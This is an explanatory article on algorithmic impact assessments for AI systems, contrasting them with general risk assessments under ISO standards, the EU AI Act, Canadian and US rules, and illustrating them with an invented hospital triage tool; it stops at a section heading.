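# Algorithmic impact assessments for AI systems: scope, methods and how they differ from general risk assessments

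## How an impact assessment differs from a general risk assessment

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented study of how an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or any other system that automates decisions, may affect people, groups and society. An organisation carries it out before using the system and repeats it as the system changes. Canada's federal government requires one for its automated decision systems, and international standards bodies have published guidance for organisations of every kind.

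A general risk assessment is broader than an impact assessment. In it, an organisation identifies, analyses and rates whatever could stop it from meeting its own objectives, such as a warehouse fire, a lawsuit or a failing supplier. The two can look similar on paper, since both list things that could go wrong, with a rating and a countermeasure for each. But in an impact assessment, the organisation examines what its system may do to other people, whether or not the organisation itself would suffer.

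### The triage tool

The example used throughout is invented, including its figures. A hospital uses an AI tool to sort its 60,000 emergency patients a year into urgent and can-wait. The tool reads each patient's record and a free-text referral letter from another doctor, and a nurse reviews each result. Of these patients, 6,000 are truly urgent. The tool marks 5,700 of them as urgent and misses the other 300, or 5%.

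The 300 are urgent patients the tool misses before the nurse looks, nearly six a week. The hospital has to find out how many of them she catches. They make up one in twenty of the urgent patients and one in two hundred of everyone who arrives. A manager who watches the whole department will tend to see the smaller fraction, although a patient with a bleed on the brain faces the larger one.

### Basic vocabulary

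Harm is damage to a person, a group, property or the environment. The EU AI Act's recitals cover physical, psychological, societal and economic harm (Council of the European Union, 2024). If the tool marks a heart-attack patient as "can wait", the harm is the heart muscle that dies during the extra hours.

An impact is any effect of the system on people or society, good or bad, as the assessment describes it. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, argue that assessors construct impacts to stand in for the harms people experience, because an institution can only act on something it can write down and compare. They see a risk that the impact will stop matching the harm. For example, if the hospital records "minutes of delay" as its impact, it will miss the patient who gave up waiting and went home.

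A hazard is a condition of the system or its setting that can lead to harm without anyone intending it. For instance, the tool might give too little weight to a symptom that the referring doctor mentions only in the last line. A threat is a person or event that could exploit a weakness in the system, such as someone who words a letter to move one patient up the queue.

Likelihood is how probable a harm is, and severity is how bad it would be. The tool has a 5% chance of error when a patient is truly urgent. The severity of that error varies a good deal, because a patient with a broken wrist can wait longer for treatment than a patient having a stroke.

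A control is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm, such as the nurse's review in this case. Inherent risk is the risk before controls apply, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. The difference between the two here depends on how well the nurse's review works. The review may become less reliable during a night shift, because a nurse who has repeatedly seen the tool get it right may stop reading the letters.

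### Whose objectives?

The usual reference for general risk assessment is *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), known as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it for any organisation and any type of risk. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a consequence as the outcome of an event affecting objectives. Taken literally, these definitions imply that an event that injures somebody without affecting the organisation's objectives has no consequence, and so poses no risk.

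The two approaches would rate the harm to the 300 missed patients differently (the ratings, like the figures, are invented). In this example, the hospital's stated objectives are to see patients within a target time, stay within budget and keep the public's confidence. Its risk managers know the tool will miss these patients. They expect some complaints and a few legal claims, which the insurer will pay, but the tool also shortens the queue. They settle on a medium rating, which is defensible when they are assessing risk to the hospital's objectives. The impact assessors look at what could happen to the patients. Some could die or permanently lose the use of a limb, and none of them chose the tool or perhaps even knew of it. The assessors therefore give the highest severity rating, without taking the hospital's insurance into account.

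An event can also rank as more serious in the risk assessment than in the impact assessment. If a server failure takes the tool offline for a day, the nurses go back to sorting by hand, the hospital misses its waiting-time target and it pays for extra shifts. The risk managers consider this serious, but the impact assessors may consider it minor if the nurses sort about as well without the tool.

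A hospital exists to heal people, so harm to patients is arguably already a failure to meet its objectives. ISO lets an organisation set objectives of any kind, and if a hospital included "no patient comes to avoidable harm" among them, its risk assessment would be similar to an impact assessment. The two differ more for a lender or a landlord, whose objectives may have nothing to do with the people they turn down.

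Even in the hospital, the two assessments overlap less than they seem to. ISO describes an "effect" as a deviation from the expected. Suppose the managers, out of concern for patients, set a target for the tool to catch at least 95% of urgent cases, and it catches 5,700 of 6,000, which is exactly 95%. The tool has met the target, so nothing has deviated from the expected, and the only risk left to record is that it might do worse next year. The risk assessment omits the 300 patients the tool missed because the target allowed for them. An impact assessment still includes them because the assessors count effects on people, whether or not those effects were expected.

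Some of the trouble comes from the word "risk". *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), warns that standards define it in significantly different ways. ISO 31000 and related standards use it for both positive and negative deviations from objectives, while some other standards, such as those on safety, use it only for bad outcomes. A finance director and a clinical engineer discussing "the risk of the triage tool" can therefore mean different things.

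### Benefits, consultation, publication and refusal

Several lesser differences follow from the main one, and most are matters of degree.

Both kinds of assessment can count benefits. A risk in ISO's sense may be positive, but the benefit is to the organisation's objectives, whereas impact assessors look for benefits to the people affected. In the triage case, the benefit would be that some urgent patients reach a doctor sooner. To claim it, the hospital needs to know how many urgent patients its nurses missed before it had the tool, because otherwise it can't tell whether 300 is an improvement.

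Both kinds of assessment can also involve consultation. In their AI risk guidance, ISO/IEC advise organisations to seek dialogue with diverse internal and external groups, and suggest that these groups can help define fairness criteria and identify where a human should oversee the system. This consultation informs the organisation, which then makes the decisions. Many proponents of impact assessment want the affected people to hold some power as well. Watkins and colleagues describe accountability as a relation between an actor, who gives an account of the system, and a forum, which judges the account and can demand changes. In an ordinary risk assessment, the forum is usually the organisation's own management. Inviting patients to a meeting does not change who judges the account, and Watkins and colleagues stress that public participation is not the same as accountability to the public.

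A clearer difference is that risk assessments are normally internal, while Canadian federal departments must publish the final results of their AIAs on an open government website. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* includes an instruction to have privacy officials review the results before publication.

The difference that matters most in practice, I would say of any of these, is not publication but refusal.

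In a risk assessment, assessors usually take the organisation's objective as given and work out how to reach it safely. They can drop the project, but that counts as failing to meet the objective. In an impact assessment, they should consider from the start whether the system should exist at all. For the hospital, this means comparing the tool with other ways of shortening the queue, such as hiring more triage nurses.

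### From environmental statements to AI Now

Impact assessment began outside computing. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement when a proposed action may affect the "quality of the human environment". The agency studies the effects before it commits to the action, and the public can read and dispute the study. Later assessments applied the same idea to privacy, human rights and data protection. Watkins and colleagues compared these traditions, along with fiscal impact assessment, and found ten components common to all of them. They include an event that triggers the assessment, a time frame, a method, assessors, public access, and some form of redress for harms.

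Older impact assessments have a mixed record. Environmental impact statements have been credited with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values. Watkins and colleagues also cite research in which the same procedure made it easier for development projects to go ahead, and critics who see impact assessment as a mere veneer of accountability.

In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, published a general proposal for public agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) sets out five elements. An agency would assess its existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias. It would arrange for outside researchers to examine the systems over time. It would disclose its existing systems, and any new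 ones before acquiring them, and invite public comments. People could challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use before an oversight body or in court. The agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

Reisman and colleagues wanted the whole assessment process to take place before an agency signed a contract, and to apply however the agency acquired the system. In a recent case, the data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists exposed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues argue that an earlier assessment might have led the city to reject the system outright, or to address the objections before they damaged public trust.

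Reisman and colleagues also distinguished their proposed algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) from the procedure it most resembles, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk processing of personal data. The DPIA requirement is broader in that it covers companies as well as public bodies. But Reisman and colleagues objected that organisations do not share DPIAs with the public, and that the procedure includes no review by outside researchers and no way for individuals to contest the result. They feared that without such oversight, AIAs could also become a box-ticking exercise for agencies.

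### How the standards fit together

Unlike AI Now, the standards bodies made impact assessment part of an organisation's own management, alongside risk assessment. Four documents now each cover part of this work.

| Standard | Subject | Where the affected people come in |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 (2018) | Any risk an organisation faces | As stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Risk from AI, following the clauses of ISO 31000 | As groups with whom the organisation seeks dialogue |
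| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for an AI management system | In a compulsory impact assessment, separate from the risk assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | How to carry out and document an impact assessment | As the main subject |

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), is the only one of the four with binding requirements for those who adopt it. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation runs its AI work. The European standards body CEN approved the text unchanged in March 2026.

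Under 42001, an organisation must carry out both an AI risk assessment and an AI system impact assessment. In the risk assessment, it identifies the risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, analyses the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and sets a level for each risk. In the impact assessment, it works out what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. Both assessments cover effects on people, but the risk assessment considers them only when a risk affects an AI objective. The best reason for a separate impact assessment seems to be that it can identify harms that affect none of those objectives.

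ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to consider the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment, and a note adds that it can use them when it analyses consequences. The newest of the four, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as 42005, likewise has risk managers include the foreseeable impacts on individuals and societies in the organisation's overall risk assessment. In the hospital, the impact assessors might report that the tool misses 300 urgent patients a year and describe how the delay affects them. The risk managers would enter this as a consequence for individuals, add the consequences for the hospital, and judge how likely each is after the nurse's check. They would then compare the resulting level of risk with the hospital's limits and plan what to do. Management would approve the plan and the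 remaining risk.

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a comparison of 42005 with its own AI risk framework that points to the same division of labour. It matched clauses in 42005 to the framework's steps for tracking risks and for gathering feedback on how well the measurements work. It listed no matching clauses for the steps for prioritising risks, planning a response and managing risks from third parties. 42005 does have a clause on measures to address harms and benefits, but the decision about which risks to act on first belongs to risk management.

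### Overlapping labels

Outside the standards, an assessment's name does not reliably show which kind it is. The Government of Canada calls its AIA a "mandatory risk assessment tool", and the questionnaire consists of "risk questions" and "mitigation questions". But officials who fill it in must consider effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems, as well as how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. Most of this is impact assessment if the two are distinguished by whose losses they count.

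Watkins and colleagues treat "algorithmic impact assessment" as an umbrella term for a range of processes and documents. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* reports a similar lack of coherence among methods for assessing AI risks and impacts, some of which emphasise public disclosure and others internal compliance. The "consequence" column in one of these documents is a better guide to its type than the title. If the consequences listed are fines, delays and bad press, the document is a general risk assessment, even if it is titled an impact assessment.

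### Four lenses on the triage tool

Assessors commonly group a system's possible harms by kind, because each kind calls for different evidence and expertise. Four kinds cover most of what could go wrong with the triage tool.

For privacy, the assessors ask what information the tool takes from patients' records and letters, who can see it, and whether the sorting needs all of it. For bias, they ask whether the 300 missed patients are spread evenly across the hospital's population or concentrated in some groups, such as older people or those who speak little English. For safety, they ask how the tool and the nurse could together leave an urgent patient in the waiting room without anyone intending harm. For cybersecurity, they ask who might tamper with the tool or its data, and what they could make the tool do.

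A single missed patient can be a matter of both bias and safety. This happens, for example, if the tool underrates a woman's chest pain because it learned from records in which doctors had done the same. The assessors have to make sure that her case isn't left out of both categories.

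## When an assessment is required and who must do it

An organisation with hundreds of automated systems cannot study each one as closely as a hospital should study a triage tool. It therefore starts by screening each system with a short set of questions to decide whether a full assessment is required.

Whether a system needs an assessment usually depends most on the decision it feeds into. A program that ranks patients or rejects loan applications can change someone's health or legal position, while one that filters junk mail rarely does. Assessors also consider the sector, since legislators tend to list sectors such as health, credit and employment, as well as how many people the system affects and how easily those people could object or go elsewhere. An organisation can add its own thresholds. Under ISO/IEC 42005, organisations define "sensitive" uses, which call for closer study, and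 "restricted" uses, which law or internal policy limits. A hospital might treat anything that alters the order of treatment as sensitive.

The triage tool, whose figures are invented, meets all of these tests. It influences who sees a doctor first, and it sorts 60,000 people a year, many of whom are not well enough to ask how it does so.

Screening can still miss a system if a person makes the final decision. The tool's supplier could truthfully call it "decision support" because a nurse reviews each result, even though her review may be unreliable on a night shift. Laws differ on whether they cover such systems. Canada's federal rules cover a system that only gives an official a summary or a score. California's privacy regulations count a system as automated decision-making only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The tool would fall outside that definition if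 the nurse understands the result, reviews it and can overrule it. EU law falls somewhere between the two.

### Two duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include emergency patient triage and, as the National Law Review notes, employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI is high-risk under this route if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check.

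The Act divides the work between providers and deployers. The provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, must run a risk management process under Article 9 throughout the system's life. It identifies known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for the intended use and foreseeable misuse, adds findings from monitoring after the sale, and takes measures against the risks, starting with the design. The deployer, which uses the system, may have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27. For example, a provider might examine a product it will sell to two hundred hospitals, while each hospital examines its effects there.

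*Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a FRIA from deployers that are public bodies, or private organisations providing public services, for every Annex III use except critical infrastructure. It also requires one from any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital would need one for its triage tool, and a private hospital probably would too if it treats emergency patients as a public service. A supermarket chain that uses AI to reject job applicants would not need one, although hiring is an Annex III use and a rejected applicant can lose as much as a refused borrower.

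Mantelero (2024) recounts in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* how lawmakers narrowed the duty to carry out an assessment during the negotiations, so that the final Act covers fewer deployers than earlier drafts did. The European Parliament's 2023 draft placed the duty on almost every deployer of a high-risk system and gave outside bodies six weeks to comment. In the final Act, a recital only suggests that deployers involve affected groups where appropriate.

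Article 27(1) lists six elements of the assessment.

| Item | What the deployer must set out | The triage tool (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | Sorting on arrival, followed by the nurse's review |
| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Around the clock, for about 164 patients a day |
| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Emergency patients, including those who cannot speak for themselves |
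| (d) | The specific risks of harm to them, taking the provider's information into account | An urgent patient waits because the tool marked him "can wait" |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use | Who reviews each result, and with what time and authority |
| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Who can switch the tool off, and where a family can complain |

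The list covers less than the impact assessment AI Now proposed. It has no item on benefits, alternatives to the system or whether the deployer should use it at all. Item (f) concerns what happens after a risk has materialised. A hospital could answer all six items honestly and still adopt a tool it should have rejected.

The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products, but does not have to wait for approval. A deployer that is a public authority must also enter a summary of its findings in an EU database. If the hospital has already addressed some of the same issues in its data protection impact assessment, it can refer to the relevant parts or copy them in.

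### Dates and exemptions

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed them by adopting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI). Providers and deployers now have until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the regulation's recitals, the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

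Some systems fall under both dates. For example, a triage tool is an Annex III system and may also be a medical device. Article 113 sets the dates but has no separate rule for the overlap. Since the FRIA duty applies to Annex III systems, the hospital would be wise to plan for December 2027.

One way a system can fall outside the high-risk rules is under Article 6(3), which lets a provider decide that its Annex III system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health or behaviour. The triage tool reads patients' records to judge how ill they are, so its supplier probably could not rely on this exception.

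The weakness of this exception is that the provider decides whether its own system qualifies. The provider must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in the EU database, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept these safeguards. A deployer may struggle to notice a wrong classification, because a provider that considers its system low-risk has no duty to supply the documents that would reveal the mistake.

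The Omnibus limits the product route by specifying that AI used solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component. Whatever the supplier calls it, though, AI still counts as one if its failure would endanger health.

A system that the provider put on the market before the relevant date is also exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. The recitals extend this to every later unit of the same type and model. On that wording, a bank could start using a credit-scoring system in 2029 without having to do a FRIA, if the provider had sold the same unchanged system to somebody else before December 2027. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

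### The draft FRIA questionnaire

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form deployers will use to report their FRIAs. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, drafted it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The form's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). An accompanying draft notice gives guidance on who must carry out a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

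The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to express interest by 4 December 2026 in trying it on one of their own systems. Once the European Commission adopts the final version, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

A standard form makes assessments easier to compare, and small deployers will probably welcome it. It also determines what most of them will consider. The six items don't cover alternatives or refusal, so a form that follows them closely will omit both unless the final version adds questions about them.

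### Canada's five tests

Canada's rules are based on the decision being made and are not limited to AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists five tests, and the directive applies only to systems that meet all of them.

- A federal department uses the system. About 97 institutions count as departments, but the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces do not.
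- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment.
- It is in production or about to be.

Under the judgment test, the directive covers some very simple programs. It applies to software that sorts applications by complexity using criteria that a machine worked out, but not to software that sorts them by age and province under rules fixed in legislation, because applying those rules never required judgment. Hand-written rules can also be in scope if officials based them on their own experience and discretion.

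The guide also covers software that summarises a client's information for the official who decides on eligibility. An EU provider might try to exempt the same software as preparatory, as long as it did no profiling. The Canadian approach seems sounder here, because an official who reads only the summary can't consider what it left out.

Even a small pilot counts as production if its results contribute to decisions about real clients, so the directive applies to it. The directive does not apply to research on sample data or to work in a test environment whose results affect nobody.

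Under the instructions for the Canadian AIA, departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, while the answers can still change the design, and again before production, to confirm that the answers match the system as built. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the final results before production begins. When a department buys a finished system, the first assessment is of little use unless the department completes it before signing the contract.

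The triage tool would escape all this if the hospital were in Canada, because hospitals there generally answer to the provinces.

### The United States and South Korea

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system with human oversight can still be high-impact. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must complete an AI impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its potential impacts and its costs, and includes an independent review and a plan for reassessment. Agencies had a year to make existing systems comply or stop using them. An agency's chief AI officer can waive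 requirements, and limited pilots can be exempt, so the memorandum is looser than the Canadian directive when a system is first used on real people.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required private deployers to assess systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential" decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. Deployers were to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026. A company should check the text now in force before planning around the 2024 duties.

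California's privacy law covers some of the same decisions. Under regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026, a business must carry out a risk assessment before it processes personal information in ways that pose a significant risk to privacy. Such processing includes selling personal information and using automated technology to make a significant decision about a person. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues. Although the regulations call this a "risk assessment", it is closer to an impact assessment because it covers how the processing may affect consumers.

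South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer products or services using high-impact AI, a class that includes healthcare, must "endeavour" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights beforehand, which is weaker than a duty to assess it. But the law adds an incentive by having public bodies give preference to products that have been assessed, which may matter a good deal to a company that sells to public hospitals.

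### What the provider and the deployer each know

The EU divides the work according to what each side can find out. Before using the triage tool, the hospital cannot count the patients the tool will miss, so it has to rely on the provider's tests, which may come from hospitals with different patients and record systems. The hospital also cannot see for itself what data the tool was trained on or which failures the provider has already noticed.

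Article 13 of the Act partly closes this gap. The provider must supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The deployer draws on these instructions for item (d) of the FRIA. But the usefulness of an accuracy figure depends on how well the provider explains how it was measured. A careful hospital would use the contract to secure more, such as the right to run the tool on its own past cases before buying it.

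The provider also lacks relevant information. It does not know that this hospital has a single triage nurse after midnight, or that some local doctors write their letters in haste and put the worst symptom last. Mantelero's main objection to relying on Article 9 is that the provider's assessment covers only the product and misses the context in which people encounter it. The same software can harm a right such as non-discrimination in one hospital and not in another.

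Article 9 requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse and the presumable context of use, and a conscientious provider could predict that night shifts are thinly staffed. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and staffing is not one of them. The objection therefore holds for anything that depends on the particular site. It is also the best argument against the narrow scope of Article 27, because where no deployer must carry out a FRIA, as in most private hiring, the provider's guess about context may be the only one recorded.

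Article 27 allows a deployer, in similar cases, to rely on a previous FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This is sensible for two wards with the same staff and patients, but much less so for a small hospital using the assessment of a large one that has three nurses at the desk.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital had set up a general-purpose chatbot to sort referral letters instead of buying a triage tool, it would probably have become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to carry out the Article 9 process as well as the FRIA.

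The original provider must then help. Since the Omnibus, this includes handing over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. A provider that fails to do so can now be fined. But it doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that overlooks such a clause could end up with all the provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

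### What reopens an assessment

An assessment describes a system at one moment, but the system and its surroundings change. Article 27 requires the deployer to update the information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. This wording leaves the judgment to the deployer, which has some reason to avoid looking closely for changes.

Under the Canadian guide, a department needs a new and updated AIA if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, changes the population of clients affected, or uses the system for another service. It does not need one for routine maintenance, security patches, a move to another host, or retraining the model in a way that does not significantly affect how the system works. In California, businesses must review their assessments at least every three years and update them within 45 days of a material change.

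The exemption for retraining is hard to apply because a department can't tell whether retraining has made a significant difference until it has tested the new version, and even then an overall score may not reveal it. In the invented case, the tool could still catch 5,700 of the 6,000 urgent patients after an update from the supplier, but the 300 it misses might include more elderly patients than before. The hospital could find this out by running both versions on the same past records and comparing the results patient by patient.

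An assessment can become outdated even when the software stays the same. For example, if a nearby children's clinic closes and its patients start coming to the emergency department, the tool will be sorting people whom the assessors never considered. This is a change in the population of clients under Canada's rules, and it makes item (c) of the EU assessment out of date. Somebody at the hospital has to notice the change, which is more likely if the assessment names the person responsible for checking and sets a date for the check.

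### The model, the system and the use

All these rules depend on whether the assessors are assessing a model, a system or a use. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus everything needed to operate it, including an interface, instructions, data and permissions. A use is that system in a particular setting, with particular staff running it and particular people affected by it.

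The same language model could sort patients' referral letters or summarise football reports, so an assessment of the model alone can identify general weaknesses but not the people they will harm. Article 9 requires an assessment of the system and Article 27 an assessment of its use. Evidence about the model still matters to both, for example that it often overlooks details late in a long text.

The boundary of the system is harder to draw for an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps and uses other software along the way. What an agent can do to people depends heavily on its connectors, which link it to an organisation's files and programs. Kumar's *The FRIA is coming* (October 2026) reports that privacy and compliance teams can usually describe the model, the vendor and the intended use, but are much less certain when he asks whether the system can read email or search personnel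 files. This is one practitioner's experience, not a survey, but it is consistent with most of the legal tests, which start from a decision or a purpose and barely cover access.

Giving the triage tool more access could create new risks even if the model stayed the same. Suppose the hospital turned it into an agent that, besides labelling patients, could search every patient's record, message referring doctors and cancel scan appointments. The model might still miss the same 300 patients, but the agent could also make mistakes that the nurse who reviews the label would not see, such as revealing one patient's diagnosis in a message about another or cancelling a scan that somebody needed.

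Kumar argues that a connector's permissions often matter more than the model's architecture, and asks whether an organisation enforces them for each user or grants them to the application as a whole. If the hospital's agent has the application's broad access, a receptionist who asks about one appointment could receive details from records she has no right to open.

The assessors therefore need a list of everything the agent can reach. For each connection, the list should show whether the agent can only read data or can also change, send or delete it, and whose permissions the agent uses. The assessors also need to consider the connections together, since an agent that can read confidential records and send messages can do harm that neither ability would allow alone. Adding a connector later changes the system even if the model stays the same, and should reopen the assessment. No item in Article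 27 requires such a list, but the hospital could not properly answer item (d), on the specific risks of harm, without one.

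## Describing the system and identifying who could be harmed

Before specialists examine privacy, bias, safety or cybersecurity, the assessors need to agree on one description of the system, its setting and the people it affects. Otherwise, the privacy officer may assume a triage tool reads referral letters while the safety engineer assumes it reads only test results. Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42005 lists what this description should contain, and an annex gives an example template.

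Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022), which the company wrote for its own teams, covers many of the same topics and is more practical than the headings alone, which are little help to someone filling them in. It works through the example of a system that predicts how long surgery patients will stay in hospital, so that staff can allocate beds.

### Purpose and uses

A useful statement of purpose names the users and explains how they do the task today and what the system should improve. For the triage tool, whose details are invented, it might explain that nurses used to read the letters in order of arrival and sometimes reached an urgent one late. If the hospital writes "improve patient flow" instead, the assessors can't tell whether the tool has succeeded, because sending people home too early would also improve flow.

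ISO/IEC define an intended use as one the developers designed the system for, and any other use as unintended. Microsoft asks its teams to state who will use the system, for what and where. In the bed example, the team also imagined an insurer refusing to pay for days beyond the predicted stay. At the triage hospital, a ward might use the tool's labels to decide who gets a bed. Nobody has tested the tool for this purpose, and if the description leaves that use out, a ward manager may take the 95% catch rate as evidence that the labels are good enough for it.

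### Data, algorithm and model

The data entry should give the source of the records, the years and patients they cover, their known gaps, and who decided which past cases counted as urgent. A description such as "historical hospital data" is too vague, as Microsoft's example shows. Patients on low incomes may have gone home early because they could not afford to stay. A system trained on their records may predict short stays for other poor patients who are seriously ill. Assessors can look for this bias only if they know where the data came from.

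ISO/IEC ask for separate information on algorithms and models, including how each was developed. For the triage tool, the entry should give the version in use, its inputs, its test results and the score at which "can wait" becomes "urgent". A hospital that does not record the version can't be sure that the provider's tests apply to the version it uses.

The entry should also explain what the output represents. Microsoft warns against a system that infers emotion from smiles, since people smile for many reasons. The triage tool has a similar weakness if it learned from earlier nurses' decisions, because its "urgent" label means that a nurse would have called the case urgent, which is not quite the same as the patient needing a doctor quickly.

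### Deployment setting

Under this heading, 42005 covers the geographical area, the languages, and the complexity and constraints of the place where people will use the system. For the hospital, that includes the languages in which doctors write their letters, how busy the department gets, and what the nurse sees on her screen.

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit by their organisation, Eticas, of Robot Laura, a tool that predicts when patients will deteriorate. By 2021 the tool had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian centres. The auditors found gaps in data protection and in how the tool's outputs fitted into existing infrastructure and decision-making. An assessor who had only the model's documentation would probably have missed the second problem. Similarly, a safety assessor who reads only that a system is used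 in a "hospital emergency department" has no reason to ask what happens when one nurse is covering two desks.

### Who is affected

ISO/IEC divide interested parties into those the system affects directly and other relevant parties. Their definition is broad because it includes anyone who can "perceive itself to be affected". A patient who wrongly believes that an AI system moved her to the back of the queue is therefore an interested party, and that belief may keep her from seeking care next time.

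Microsoft gives its teams ten prompts for finding such people, from end users and malicious actors to bystanders and family members. In the bed example, the team split surgery patients into emergency and scheduled cases because the predictions were less accurate for emergencies. It left out past patients, reasoning that their training data was anonymous and the system could no longer affect them. That reasoning seems hasty, because a past patient can come back as a new one, and anonymised records can sometimes be traced to a person.

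A single entry for "patients" would hide most of what matters in the triage case. The hospital could start with this list instead.

| Group (invented case) | Possible effect | What the hospital needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients marked "can wait" | Late treatment, unless the nurse catches the error | How many of the 300 she catches, and who they are |
| Urgent patients marked correctly | A doctor sees them sooner | How long such patients waited before the tool |
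| Patients who are not urgent | A longer wait when others move ahead | How much longer, and how many of them the tool wrongly marks as urgent |
| Patients with thin records or hurried letters | The tool has less information about them | Whether it misses more of them |
| People named in a patient's notes | The tool processes facts about them, such as a brother's illness | Whether the sorting needs those facts |
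| Triage nurses | Less practice at sorting, and blame for overruling the tool or failing to | How much time and authority they have |
| Referring doctors | Pressure to write letters that suit the tool | Whether the letters become less useful for treatment |
| Relatives and carers | Extra care for someone whom a delay has harmed | Where they can question a result |

The 54,000 patients who are not urgent, nine-tenths of the total, are easy to forget because the 5% error rate does not apply to them. They wait longer when other patients are marked "urgent", even correctly. Most of them will lose only some time, but a long wait can be very hard on a person with dementia.

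### Benefits, harms, failures and misuse

An entry for a harm should describe what the system does, what staff then do, and what happens to a person as a result. "Risk of bias" is too vague to rate or to match with a control. "The tool gives too little weight to symptoms described in poor English, the nurse accepts the label, and a patient with sepsis waits" identifies two places where the hospital could intervene. Benefits need the same detail, or the assessors will be weighing specific harms against vague benefits.

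ISO/IEC cover failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse under a separate heading. They define such misuse as unintended use that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", which would include a busy doctor marking every letter "urgent". The definition excludes outside hackers because they are not intended users, although Microsoft counts hacking as misuse. Assessors use threat modelling for deliberate attacks and hazard analysis for accidental failures.

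Some harms involve neither failure nor misuse. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, calls this the "specification dilemma". Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest when it makes an error, but it can also deter people from joining a protest when it works exactly as specified. The longer wait for non-urgent patients also happens when the system works as specified, so a team that looks only for failures will miss it.

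### Ways of finding harms

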